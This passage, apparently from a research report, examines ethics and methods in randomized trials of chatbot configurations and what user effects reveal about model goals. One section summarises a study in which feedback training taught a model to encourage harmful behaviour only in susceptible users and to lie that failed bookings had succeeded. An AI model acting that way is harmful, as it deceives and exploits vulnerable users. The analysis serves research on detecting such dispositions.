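| Trial | Who approved it | Safeguards before and during the trial | Safeguards afterwards |
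|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | WCG, a commercial review board | Monitoring for extreme use; mental health resources in the consent form and after every survey | Off-boarding procedure |
| Kirk and colleagues | The UK AI Security Institute's own process and an Oxford ethics committee | "Report Harm" button; weekly debriefs | Explanation of the aims; resources on relationships with AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Stanford University's review board | Informed consent; no monitoring described in the main paper | None described in the main paper |
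| Akbulut and colleagues | Google DeepMind's internal board | Pilot study that led to safer instructions | Disclosure of the assigned arm; removal of data on request |

None of these boards is fully independent. WCG earns fees from the organizations whose studies it reviews, though it has no stake in how ChatGPT performs. Google DeepMind's board has independent academics as chairs, but it belongs to a company that develops chatbots. University boards review studies by their own colleagues.

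### Small risks and uncertain outcomes

US regulations call a risk minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. Whether a chatbot trial meets this standard depends on whose daily life is used for comparison. In the ChatGPT trial, 47% of participants already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, so using it for five minutes a day was ordinary for them. But about 72% had never used a companion chatbot, and the trial assigned some of them to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT every day.

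In the UK trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. At the strongest dose (λ = 1), the chatbot was much more relationship-seeking than the typical model released in 2025.

The sycophancy trial is harder to describe as minimal risk. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted situations in which uncritical validation could do real harm, so they chose topics in which the participant had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. This made the test more sensitive, but participants were discussing their own lives and could act on the advice. Doing so could also harm a friend or partner who had never agreed to take part.

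Medical researchers often require equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which arm is better. The ChatGPT trial met this standard fairly well, since an engaging voice could plausibly have relieved loneliness or deepened dependence. The sycophancy trial met it less well, because nobody had a strong reason to expect three weeks of sycophancy to be good for people, and an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues had found that one sycophantic conversation made people less willing to repair a conflict.

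One reply is that equipoise comes from a doctor's duty to give each patient the best available treatment, and a researcher who recruits healthy volunteers has no such duty. On this view, a trial can include an arm that is probably worse if the risk is small, the participants consent and the knowledge is worth having. Commercial models already lean towards sycophancy, so the sycophantic arm may have been closer to people's usual experience than the neutral one.

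Researchers could avoid much of the problem by testing only changes meant to reduce the suspected harm. One group would use an ordinary commercial model and the other a less sycophantic version of it. Nobody would get a more flattering chatbot than they could already use at home, and companies would learn what they would gain by changing their product. But the difference between the groups would be smaller, so the trial would need more people.

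### Consent to something researchers must partly hide

If participants know they have the sycophantic chatbot, they may discount its praise, and the trial would then no longer measure the effect of ordinary sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore obtained informed consent without telling people which version they would get. A consent form can still describe the range of versions, for instance by saying that some chatbots will agree with users more than others. This tells people what they might be exposed to, but it may lead some to guess which one they have.

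Akbulut and colleagues concealed more from participants, presenting a long personal questionnaire as an eligibility check and then using the answers to write the profiles for the chatbot in the survey arm. The questions covered political views, illness, mental health treatment and homelessness, though people could skip any of them. The researchers also told participants that a bonus depended on their performance in the paperclip task, but everyone who completed the study received the full amount.

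To correct this, the researchers sent every participant, including those who left early, a debriefing message that named their arm and explained how the chatbot had used their information. Participants could then ask the researchers to delete their answers and conversations, and one did. This remedies the use of the data, but it cannot undo a conversation that a participant would have refused to have.

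In the debriefing, participants had to tick a box to confirm they understood that the chatbot's behavior was "not a reflection of how commercial AI systems are designed". The researchers did write the chatbot's instructions for the experiment. But they explain in their paper that they built the two personalized versions to reflect ways developers can personalize AI, and they mention similar features in Google's Gemini and in ChatGPT. The debriefing could therefore mislead a participant who disliked being profiled into thinking that commercial chatbots don't profile users.

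### Watching for harm

Before their main trial, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, read the conversations and found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content. They changed the instructions in every arm and ran further internal pilots to check that the change had worked.

Fang and colleagues monitored daily use throughout their trial and saw no extreme cases. The heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes a day. In the UK trial, participants could end any conversation and alert the researchers by pressing a "Report Harm" button, which they used only for technical problems.

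These measures suit emergencies better than the slow changes the trials were designed to study. Someone who is growing attached to a chatbot has little reason to report it, and can become dependent while using it only ten minutes a day. The weekly questionnaires would give better warning because they already measure attachment or dependence.

Chatbot trials could follow drug trials in having an independent committee that reviews the results while the trial is running and can stop an arm that is doing harm. Suppose two arms have 400 people each, and after two weeks 20 people in one arm and 4 in the other have given the highest possible answers on dependence twice in a row. If both configurations had the same effect on dependence, a gap that large would appear in only about one in a thousand trials. The committee could then contact those 20 people or end the arm. It would need a strict threshold,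 because checking every week makes false alarms more likely.

### Freedom to leave

Participants could leave any of these trials, but leaving cost them more money in some than in others. Fang and colleagues paid $100 for completing the full study. If someone who left in week three received nothing, she had a strong reason to keep talking to the chatbot even if it was doing her no good. Google DeepMind paid $20 an hour, or about $43 for five sessions of average length, plus a $4 bonus for finishing. Someone who left early kept what she had earned but lost the bonus and the pay for later sessions.

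Completion payments also reduce dropout, so the ethical and statistical aims seem to conflict. Paying separately for the final questionnaire would limit the damage from dropout, and participants who stopped using the chatbot early would lose less money.

The UK trial raised a more unusual question about participants' freedom to leave. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and allowed people to miss one session a week. In one of several tasks that tested the chatbot's influence, participants discussed with it each week how willing they were to continue in the study. It is useful to know whether a warm chatbot can talk people into staying, because a company could use the same ability to keep customers. But if the chatbot encouraged people to stay, the experiment put pressure on a decision that research ethics treats as the participant's alone.

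### The end of the trial

Taking a chatbot away from people who have become attached to it may hurt them. The UK researchers recorded rising separation distress in the final week and used the shutdown to see who would say goodbye, so the experiment itself included a loss that might harm participants.

Leaving the chatbot running would avoid the abrupt loss, but participants would keep using something the researchers suspected of fostering dependence, with no one monitoring the effects. The researchers could instead tell participants the end date at the start, reduce the sessions gradually and contact them a few weeks later. Distress on the final day may pass within days or last for months, and researchers can't tell which without a later survey.

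Kirk and colleagues gave every participant an extensive off-boarding with resources on relationships between people and AI. They report that 93.2% of participants agreed they had enjoyed the study. This suggests that few people found it unpleasant, but enjoyment is weak evidence of safety in a trial about whether people become attached to a chatbot they enjoy. The trial also left people more inclined to seek AI companionship, which they could easily find elsewhere after the study's chatbots were shut down.

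### When the law requires review

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers studies that a federal agency conducts or funds. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Universities generally require review of their staff's research on people even when it has no federal funding.

A company that compares two versions of its chatbot to decide which to release usually falls outside the rule, both because it uses no federal money and because its purpose is to make a product decision. However, the Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for studies of drugs and medical devices, which apply regardless of who funds them, so a company that tests a chatbot as a treatment for depression may need approval. Maryland also extends the federal standards to all research on people in the state.

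The UK has no general law requiring ethics review for research on people. Specific laws require it for trials of medicines and for some research on adults who cannot consent. For most other studies, universities, funders or the National Health Service require it. Companies must obey data protection law, which requires a legal basis for using personal information and a stronger one for health information. But a company can comply with that law without an independent review of whether a warmer chatbot is good for the people who get it.

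How well participants are protected depends more on who runs a study than on how risky it is. Volunteers who talked to ChatGPT about household budgets were protected by a review board, a consent form and a list of support services. Slingshot AI tested its mental health chatbot on people who had only the company's terms of service.

Defenders of product tests point out that a company may give either version to everyone without asking, and that testing a new version on a tenth of users first exposes fewer people and may reveal a problem. This is a good argument when both versions are acceptable, although Michelle Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often disapprove of a randomized comparison even when they would accept either option for everyone. The argument is weaker when the company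 suspects that one version makes people dependent, and users who do not know about a test cannot decline to take part.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute about product tests concerns *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, randomly hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and the reverse happened in the other group. The largest effect was about d = 0.02, a tenth of the effect of sycophancy on social satisfaction.

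Critics objected that Facebook had tried to change people's moods without telling them. The researchers wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy, but few people read such policies, and Facebook did not add the word "research" to the relevant passage until four months after the experiment. Cornell University's review board had decided it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers worked only with the results. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

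Kramer replied that the company wanted to know whether friends' good news made people feel worse, and that the experiment had barely affected anyone. Facebook also filters everyone's feed constantly. Meyer and other bioethicists argued that a review board could legitimately have approved the study. US rules allow a board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. The board can also require researchers to inform people afterwards. But no board made that judgment before the experiment, and users learned about the experiment from the news.

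The researchers argued that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale. The same reasoning applies to the risk, so the small effect does not resolve the ethical concerns. Facebook later set up an internal review process for its research.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A University of Zurich experiment caused an outcry even though the researchers had an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counselor. In one arm, the researchers used another model to guess the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who started the discussion, so that the reply could appeal to them. A draft paper reported that the comments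 changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

The forum's members did not know they were in an experiment, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The moderators found out only when the researchers contacted them after the experiment had ended. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The team also switched from general to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

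The researchers argued that people needed to know how persuasive AI could be in a real debate, and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. They said a person had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with material from the same forum without experimenting on its members. After the protests, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

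Unlike the people in the Zurich case, participants in the trials of chatbot configurations had signed up to talk to an AI for a study. But the Zurich case shows that ethics approval does not protect participants if researchers can ignore the committee's advice or change the plan after the committee has reviewed it.

### What companies contribute and control

The ChatGPT trial depended on OpenAI, which configured the participants' accounts for each arm and recorded the conversations. Outside researchers can run some trials without such help, by prompting a commercial model or steering an open-weight one, but they could not have altered ChatGPT's voice mode or seen how its customers used it.

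Participants gave explicit consent for the use of their conversations. Before passing the data to MIT, OpenAI removed personal information that participants had accidentally included in text or audio. This protected participants, but it also meant that the MIT team could not independently check what the company had removed.

OpenAI did not share the conversations from the accompanying study of ordinary customers. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* explains that automatic classifiers labeled nearly 40 million interactions without anyone reading them, and that only the labels were kept. This helps protect privacy, but outsiders who doubt a label cannot check it against the conversation. Both studies excluded people who reported being under 18.

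Four of the trial's eleven authors worked at OpenAI and the other seven at MIT. The personalization trial had nine authors, all at Google DeepMind. Company staff know their systems well, but their employer benefits if a feature turns out to be harmless. Even without dishonesty, that interest can influence which arms a study includes, whether it is published and what its summary emphasizes. In their joint announcement, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab used the word "importantly" to introduce the finding that the engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes. They also reported that heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, a finding unfavorable to OpenAI.

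Academic researchers also have an interest in the results, since a striking harm attracts more attention than a null result. All four teams preregistered their trials, which limits both kinds of bias. Preregistration works best when researchers also disclose departures from the plan, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in a detailed note on their covariates, models and effect sizes. But it can't reveal studies that a company chose not to run, and the March and October versions of the ChatGPT paper reached different conclusions about voice despite it.

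Releasing the data would help more with that dispute. Ibrahim et al. and Kirk et al. have published their data and code, so others can repeat their analyses. Akbulut et al. promised participants that they would permanently delete the data after finishing their analyses, which protects privacy but will eventually prevent independent checks.

Conversations are hard to release safely, because the details of people's lives often identify them, and a recorded voice identifies the speaker even without a name. Outsiders can make many checks of the results without the conversations. To find out how much of the change between the two ChatGPT papers came from adjusting for minutes of use, an outsider would need only each participant's arm, minutes, age, gender and questionnaire scores. If ages were grouped into broad bands and only approved researchers had access, the risk to participants would be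 small.

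## What an effect on users says about the model

In most of these trials, the researchers gave the chatbot the trait they wanted to study. Kirk and colleagues made a Llama model warmer by adding a vector to its activations, and Ibrahim and colleagues made GPT-4o sycophantic with a system prompt. Their results show how these traits affect people, but not how warm or sycophantic the unaltered models are.

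To draw a conclusion about a released model, researchers therefore have to measure how much of the trait it has by default and estimate how that amount affects its users. Kirk and colleagues came closest to doing both.

### Placing released models on the dose scale

Kirk and colleagues collected one reply to each of 100 test prompts from each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The models came from large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and smaller ones, such as DeepSeek and Cohere. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release.

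The team also scored the steered Llama at the trial's five doses, which lets them convert any other model's score to the λ at which the steered Llama gets the same score. The median model released in 2025 corresponds to λ = 0.28 (0.27 in another version of the paper), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.39. Attachment in the trial peaked at about λ = 0.5, so the median model falls between the unaltered Llama and the version that produced the most attachment.

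The last step is to read the effect of that dose off the dose-response curve. The invented curve that illustrated the UK results, 6λ − 2λ² − 4λ³, has roughly the right shape. Its average effects at positive and negative doses differ by 4.5 points, while the trial found a difference of 6.04 points in separation distress. Multiplying the curve by 6.04 ÷ 4.5 = 1.34 makes its difference match the trial's.

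| Chatbot | Dose (λ) | Separation distress compared with unaltered Llama, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cold version | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| Unaltered Llama | 0 | 0 |
| Median 2025 release | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.39) | +1.9 (+1.6 to +2.4) |
| Moderately warm version | 0.5 | +2.7 |
| Warmest version | 1 | 0 |

By this calculation, people who switched from the unaltered Llama to a typical 2025 release would be about 2 points sadder on a 100-point scale at the end of the week's conversations. A straight line through the same averages would give 1.1 points. Nobody in the trial used a chatbot at λ = 0.28, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve between two tested doses.

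### How reliable the estimate is

The confidence interval around 0.28 accounts for chance variation in the scores, but not for mistakes in inferring an effect on people from those scores.

The first step relies on an automatic grader. If GPT-4.1 scored every reply half a point too high, the error would cancel out, because the steered Llama's scores would be too high as well. But the grader might give higher scores to a style that commercial models have and Llama lacks, such as a particular kind of humor. In the team's validation tests, one unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points on the ten-point scale, so a bias of half a point would shift a model's estimated λ by 0.2. The median release could then have a λ anywhere from 0.07 to 0.49, and its effect on separation distress could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.7 points. People could check the grader by rating replies from many models, but in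 the calibration study they rated only Llama's.

The test prompts are also unlike ordinary use. They come from a set that language models wrote to train and test the steering vector, and some prompts in that set ask a model how it would respond to a situation instead of putting it in that situation. A model's description of its behavior may not match what it does. One reply per prompt also cannot capture behavior that develops over weeks, such as gradual self-disclosure, which the team includes in its definition of the trait. The products people use also add system prompts, memory and voices to the models.

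Applying the curve to other models is harder to justify because it describes how people responded to Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models. People might become more attached to a more capable model with the same relationship-seeking score because it is funnier or gives better advice. Users can also change a released model's manner by asking. In simulations, such requests moved the scores of strongly prompted models by about four points, which is six times the gap between the median 2025 release and the unaltered Llama. The trial's steering prevented such changes, so its participants experienced a steadier level of relationship-seeking than ordinary users do.

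The median also gives every release equal weight, although a few products account for most use. If the most popular chatbot scored at λ = 0.6 and 20 obscure ones scored at 0.2, the median would be 0.2.

Finally, the scores end in 2025. A rise of 0.95 points a year corresponds to about 0.4 units of λ. If the trend had continued, the typical 2026 release would be close to λ = 0.7, past the peak of the curve. But developers can reverse such a trend, and many users found GPT-5 colder than the model it replaced in August 2025.

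The scoring is good evidence that models released in 2025 leaned towards relationship-seeking, at least in replies to prompts of this kind. That finding does not depend on the trial. The estimate of about 2 points is much less certain because it depends on every step.

Inferring the dose from the effect is even harder, because an effect of 1.9 points on the rescaled curve fits both λ = 0.28 and λ = 0.81. Someone who knew only how attached people had become could not tell whether the chatbot was mildly relationship-seeking or so effusive that it had started to put people off.

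### A prompt changes more than one trait

A system prompt that asks for warmth may also make replies longer, more agreeable or more focused on the user's private life. Each of these changes could affect people, so the result shows the combined effect of everything the prompt changed, not of warmth alone.

Survey researchers have the same problem. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses experiments in which people read about an imaginary situation. If the text calls a country "a democracy", readers also change their guess about where the country is. A difference in their opinions could then come from the supposed location instead of from democracy. To avoid this, the versions of a text must be information equivalent, meaning they lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study.

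The chatbots in the UK trial did not meet this condition. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version were more likely to think it remembered them. Some of their attachment may have come from this false belief. That is not a problem if warmth in released models creates the same belief, because the belief is then part of how warmth works. But the result would not apply to a warm chatbot that tells its users it forgets every conversation.

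Differences in the text itself can mislead in a similar way, even if users draw no false conclusions from them. With two features that change together:

measured effect = (effect of warmth × change in warmth) + (effect of agreement × change in agreement)

A trial with one warm and one cold version measures only the combined effect of all the differences between them. In the UK trial, the steering vector raised the model's score on a sycophancy test by about 17 percentage points per unit of λ. The positive and negative doses were 1.5 units apart on average, so the relationship-seeking versions were also about 26 percentage points more sycophantic on that test.

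If only warmth affects separation distress, the 6.04-point difference amounts to about 4 points per unit of λ. If only sycophancy affects it, the difference amounts to 0.23 points per percentage point of sycophancy. Both explanations fit the trial equally well, but for a released model that is as warm as λ = 0.28 and no more sycophantic than the unaltered Llama, the first predicts 1.1 points of additional distress and the second predicts none.

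Ibrahim and colleagues reduced this problem with shared instructions on tone and formatting, but only the neutral chatbot's replies went through a second step that removed validation. Such editing can also make a text shorter or flatter, and the extra step probably delayed the replies. The two versions would have been more comparable if the sycophantic replies had gone through a similar editing step, with instructions to leave the validation in.

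Researchers are developing more precise methods for studying how texts affect people. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose using language models to generate the texts that people read in an experiment. The model's internal activations describe each text in detail, which can help separate the feature under study from others that nobody thought to label. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) includes a rubric for rating how natural a text is, from repetitive and barely usable to fluid. This matters because people might dislike a heavily steered chatbot simply for writing badly.

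These methods suit single texts better than month-long conversations, in which the user writes half of the material. Researchers can set the chatbot's instructions in advance, but not the conversations that follow. For instance, users may tell a warm chatbot more about a divorce, which gives it more personal details to respond to.

### A disposition without a measurable effect

A trial that finds no effect on users does not show that the model lacks a disposition. In their October analysis of the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although the chatbots behaved differently across conditions.

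Comparing arms also cannot reveal a disposition that every arm shares. All nine arms of the ChatGPT trial used GPT-4o. If the model tended to affirm users in text and in both voices, any effect of that tendency would be the same in every arm, so the comparison would not show it. Researchers would need a group that used a different model or no chatbot to detect it.

### Harm without a goal

Harm to users does not show that a model aims to harm them. A trial of two maths tutors is a useful example because the harm was clear and had a simple explanation.

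In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey access to tutors built on GPT-4. The trial ran in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students solved practice problems with the help allowed in their arm, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

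The researchers assigned whole classrooms to three arms. The control classes used their notes and textbooks. In the GPT Base arm, students had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, with a prompt that contained the current problem and instructions to act as a tutor and help solve it. The GPT Tutor prompt also contained the correct solution, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

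Scores ran from 0 to 1. The table shows how each tutor's classes differed from the control classes.

| | Control average | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 0.284 | +0.137 (48% higher) | +0.361 (127% higher) |
| Exam, without help | 0.321 | −0.054 (17% lower) | −0.004 (not significant) |

The drop in exam scores with GPT Base had an effect size of about d = 0.19, close to the effects of sycophancy in the three-week trial. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, although they had not.

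The two tutors differed in more than one way, so the exam results alone do not show what caused the harm. GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students its own mistakes, or students might have copied its answers without learning the method. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, tested the first explanation by comparing scores across problems. The tutor's logical errors greatly reduced students' scores on the practice problems where they occurred, but had no significant effect on the matching exam problems. The evidence that arithmetic errors affected exam scores was weak. The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used it as a crutch.

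This explanation does not require GPT-4 to have aimed at worse exam results. The model had instructions to help with the problem in front of the student, and it did so when asked. The harm almost disappeared when the same weights were used with a different prompt. If GPT-4 had been trying to hold students back, it should have tried other methods, such as confusing hints, when its instructions ruled out giving answers. The trial did not test for goals, but its results give no reason to suspect that GPT-4 had the goal of harming students' learning.

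The effect of such a tool also depends on how people use it. In a randomized experiment, Germán Reyes found that access to AI made little difference to the quality of students' essays at the time, but those given access wrote better essays than the others a week later, without AI. These later gains were larger among students who had used AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text had immediate gains that disappeared when they lost access. Students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison between these two groups is not randomized. Still, the contrast with the maths trial makes it hard to treat harm or benefit to learning as a property of the model itself.

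### When training rewards approval

Effects on users can be evidence about models because they can influence training. If a developer trains a model on users' ratings, the model will do more of whatever users rate highly. A trial that shows people rating a trait highly therefore also shows that such training would push models toward that trait.

This argument applies only to effects that can influence training. Kirk and colleagues suggest that models may already be social and sycophantic because they are trained on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. An effect on loneliness after a month would not shape a model in this way unless a developer measured loneliness and trained on it.

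A modest majority preference can determine which chatbot everyone gets. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of people wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. If a developer gave everyone the style that most people chose, the 45% who preferred something else would also get a sycophantic chatbot.

Training can also lead a model to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained Llama to make the replies in thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in thumbs-down conversations less likely, then collected new conversations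 and repeated the process.

The researchers tried this in four settings. In one, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and liked it when the chatbot encouraged them. In another, the chatbot's booking tool failed where users couldn't see it, and users were unhappy when the chatbot told them about the error. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged harmful behavior in the first setting and lied to users in the second, telling them their bookings had succeeded. The researchers saw similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

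In a further experiment, most of the simulated users with harmful temptations preferred sound advice, and only 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize these susceptible users from their background and encourage only them. To see why in a simplified calculation, suppose a user's approval is 1 for the kind of reply they reward and 0 for the other kind.

| The model's behavior | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
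|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval, so training favors it even though the gain is only 0.02.

An ordinary trial would probably miss this disposition. An arm of 400 people would include about eight susceptible users. If the encouragement harmed each of them by one standard deviation, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people per arm. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the disposition, since the targeted model scored no differently from the original. Scoring 100 models on 100 prompts would miss such behavior too, unless some of the prompts described susceptible users.

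The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding conversations from safety datasets, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's benchmark scores. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, Llama stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking if they wanted to travel in such weather.

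The model switched tactics only because the researchers trained it again with the filter in place. That training produced another way to avoid bad ratings once the first was blocked. The switch may look like evidence of a goal, but the retrained model may simply have a new habit. The model would have to change tactics without further training to show that it has a goal itself.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often showed a willingness to deceive people for their supposed benefit. Taken at face value, this would be evidence of an intent to manipulate. The researchers are cautious because a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its reply. They suggest that training made the model good at justifying whatever had earned approval.

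The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show that this has happened in any commercial chatbot. The researchers simulated users who rewarded harmful replies, and they did not test the models on real people. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 included training on users' ratings, among other changes, but nobody has shown that the update singled out susceptible users.

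### Manipulation with and without intent

Whether the simulated chatbot manipulated its users depends partly on the definition. Under some definitions, manipulation requires intent, meaning that the manipulator chooses certain words because they will change what someone believes or does, and would choose others if those worked better. This report defines a goal in a similar way. Neither an effect on users nor a record of the training can establish this intent, because both would be the same for a model with a fixed habit of using those words.

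Other accounts of manipulation do not require intent. Under these accounts, a behavior is manipulative if it influences people by bypassing their judgment and exists because that influence succeeded. Some orchids, for example, have no intentions but evolved to resemble female wasps because the resemblance fooled males into pollinating them. By this standard, the simulated chatbot did manipulate susceptible users, since it had learned to encourage them from the approval that encouragement received in training. GPT Base did not manipulate students, because it openly gave them the answers they asked for, and there is no evidence that training favored giving answers because doing so left students less able to solve problems alone.

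How useful a trial is depends on which account of manipulation is used. If manipulation requires intent, a trial of effects on users can at most suggest where to look for it. If intent isn't required, a trial can provide half of the evidence by showing that a behavior changes people in ways they would object to. The rest can come from the developer's training records, but companies rarely publish these in enough detail.

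Requiring intent before calling a model manipulative distinguishes manipulation from other harm. A maths tutor, for example, can be bad for its users without manipulating them. But this requirement could lead a regulator to ignore a chatbot that reliably exploits lonely people if nobody can prove that it intends to.

Chatbots may cause serious harm without manipulating anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to take part. As AI takes over more of the roles people play in them, people could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power. A similar process could affect personal relationships. If everyone took some of their problems to a chatbot instead of a friend, each person would also hear fewer problems from others and might feel less needed, even though every chatbot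 had done what its user wanted.

The randomized trials could not detect this kind of harm because they assigned individuals to chatbots while nearly everyone around them kept the same habits. They also surveyed only the participants, not the friends who would otherwise have heard from them. A trial could instead assign whole groups, such as student residences, and survey every resident, including those who never use a chatbot. This would measure a social effect directly, but it would provide no more evidence about the model's goals than the existing trials do.

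### Designs that would reveal more

The simplest improvement would be to include unmodified models as arms. According to Fang and colleagues, the text arm in the ChatGPT trial used ordinary ChatGPT, but both voice arms had altered personalities. A trial could assign people to several released models, without added instructions, and to a group with no chatbot. Any difference would then come from the models as their developers released them.

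However, the trial compared only two models, which differ in many ways, so it could not show which trait caused the effect. To find out, researchers would have to score each model's traits separately and include enough models to see whether, for example, warmer ones consistently have larger effects.

Trials that use prompts need variety for the same reason. A single prompt for warmth has its own side effects, and another wording would have different ones. If researchers write several prompts for each version of the trait, the margin of error should reflect the number of prompts as well as the number of people:

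standard error = √(2 × (τ² ÷ m + σ² ÷ (m × n)))

Here m is the number of prompts per version, n is the number of people per prompt, σ is how much people differ, and τ is how much the effects of equally warm prompts differ. Suppose σ is 1, τ is 0.1, and each version has 400 people.

| Design | Margin of error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One prompt, 400 people, ignoring differences between prompts | ±0.14 |
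| One prompt, 400 people, counting those differences | ±0.31 |
| Ten prompts, 40 people each | ±0.16 |

A trial with one prompt per version cannot estimate τ, so its researchers would normally report ±0.14. That figure is correct for the two prompts they used, but it greatly overstates how precisely they know the effect of warmth in general. Using ten prompts takes almost no extra resources and nearly halves the true margin. The same formula applies to released models, with m as the number of models. Bastani and colleagues dealt with a related problem by basing their margins of error on classrooms, because they had assigned classrooms rather than individual students.

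Researchers can also test for targeting without participants, by sending a model the same message from two simulated users who differ only in their background. Williams and colleagues did this with an independent user and a susceptible one. This is more efficient than waiting for a susceptible user to turn up. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none. Choosing which backgrounds to try is difficult, because a model may have learned to respond to a sign of vulnerability that outsiders have not thought of.

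To test whether a chatbot has a particular goal, researchers have to change which actions would achieve it. If a chatbot answers every goodbye with a line about missing the user, for example, they could create simulated users who react to the line in different ways, and make sure the chatbot can see those reactions in the conversation or in its memory.

| Situation | If the line is a habit | If the goal is to keep people talking |
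|---|---|---|
| The line keeps the user talking | Uses the line | Uses the line |
| The line makes the user leave sooner | Keeps using it | Drops it and tries something else |
| A quiz keeps the user talking longer | Keeps using the line | Switches to quizzes |
| The user has to leave whatever the chatbot writes | Keeps using the line | Has no reason to use it |

Only the first situation resembles an ordinary trial, and there the two explanations predict the same behavior. They predict different behavior in the others, although a chatbot could also drop the line because it has learned to avoid annoying people. Researchers could check this with users who enjoy hearing the line but leave sooner because of it. A chatbot whose goal is to please users would keep using the line with them, while one whose goal is to prolong conversations would stop.

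The users in these tests should also differ from those in the model's training. A model trained on millions of conversations may have learned separate habits for many kinds of people, such as flattering some and offering quizzes to others. If the test users resemble people from training, these habits could look just like pursuit of a goal.
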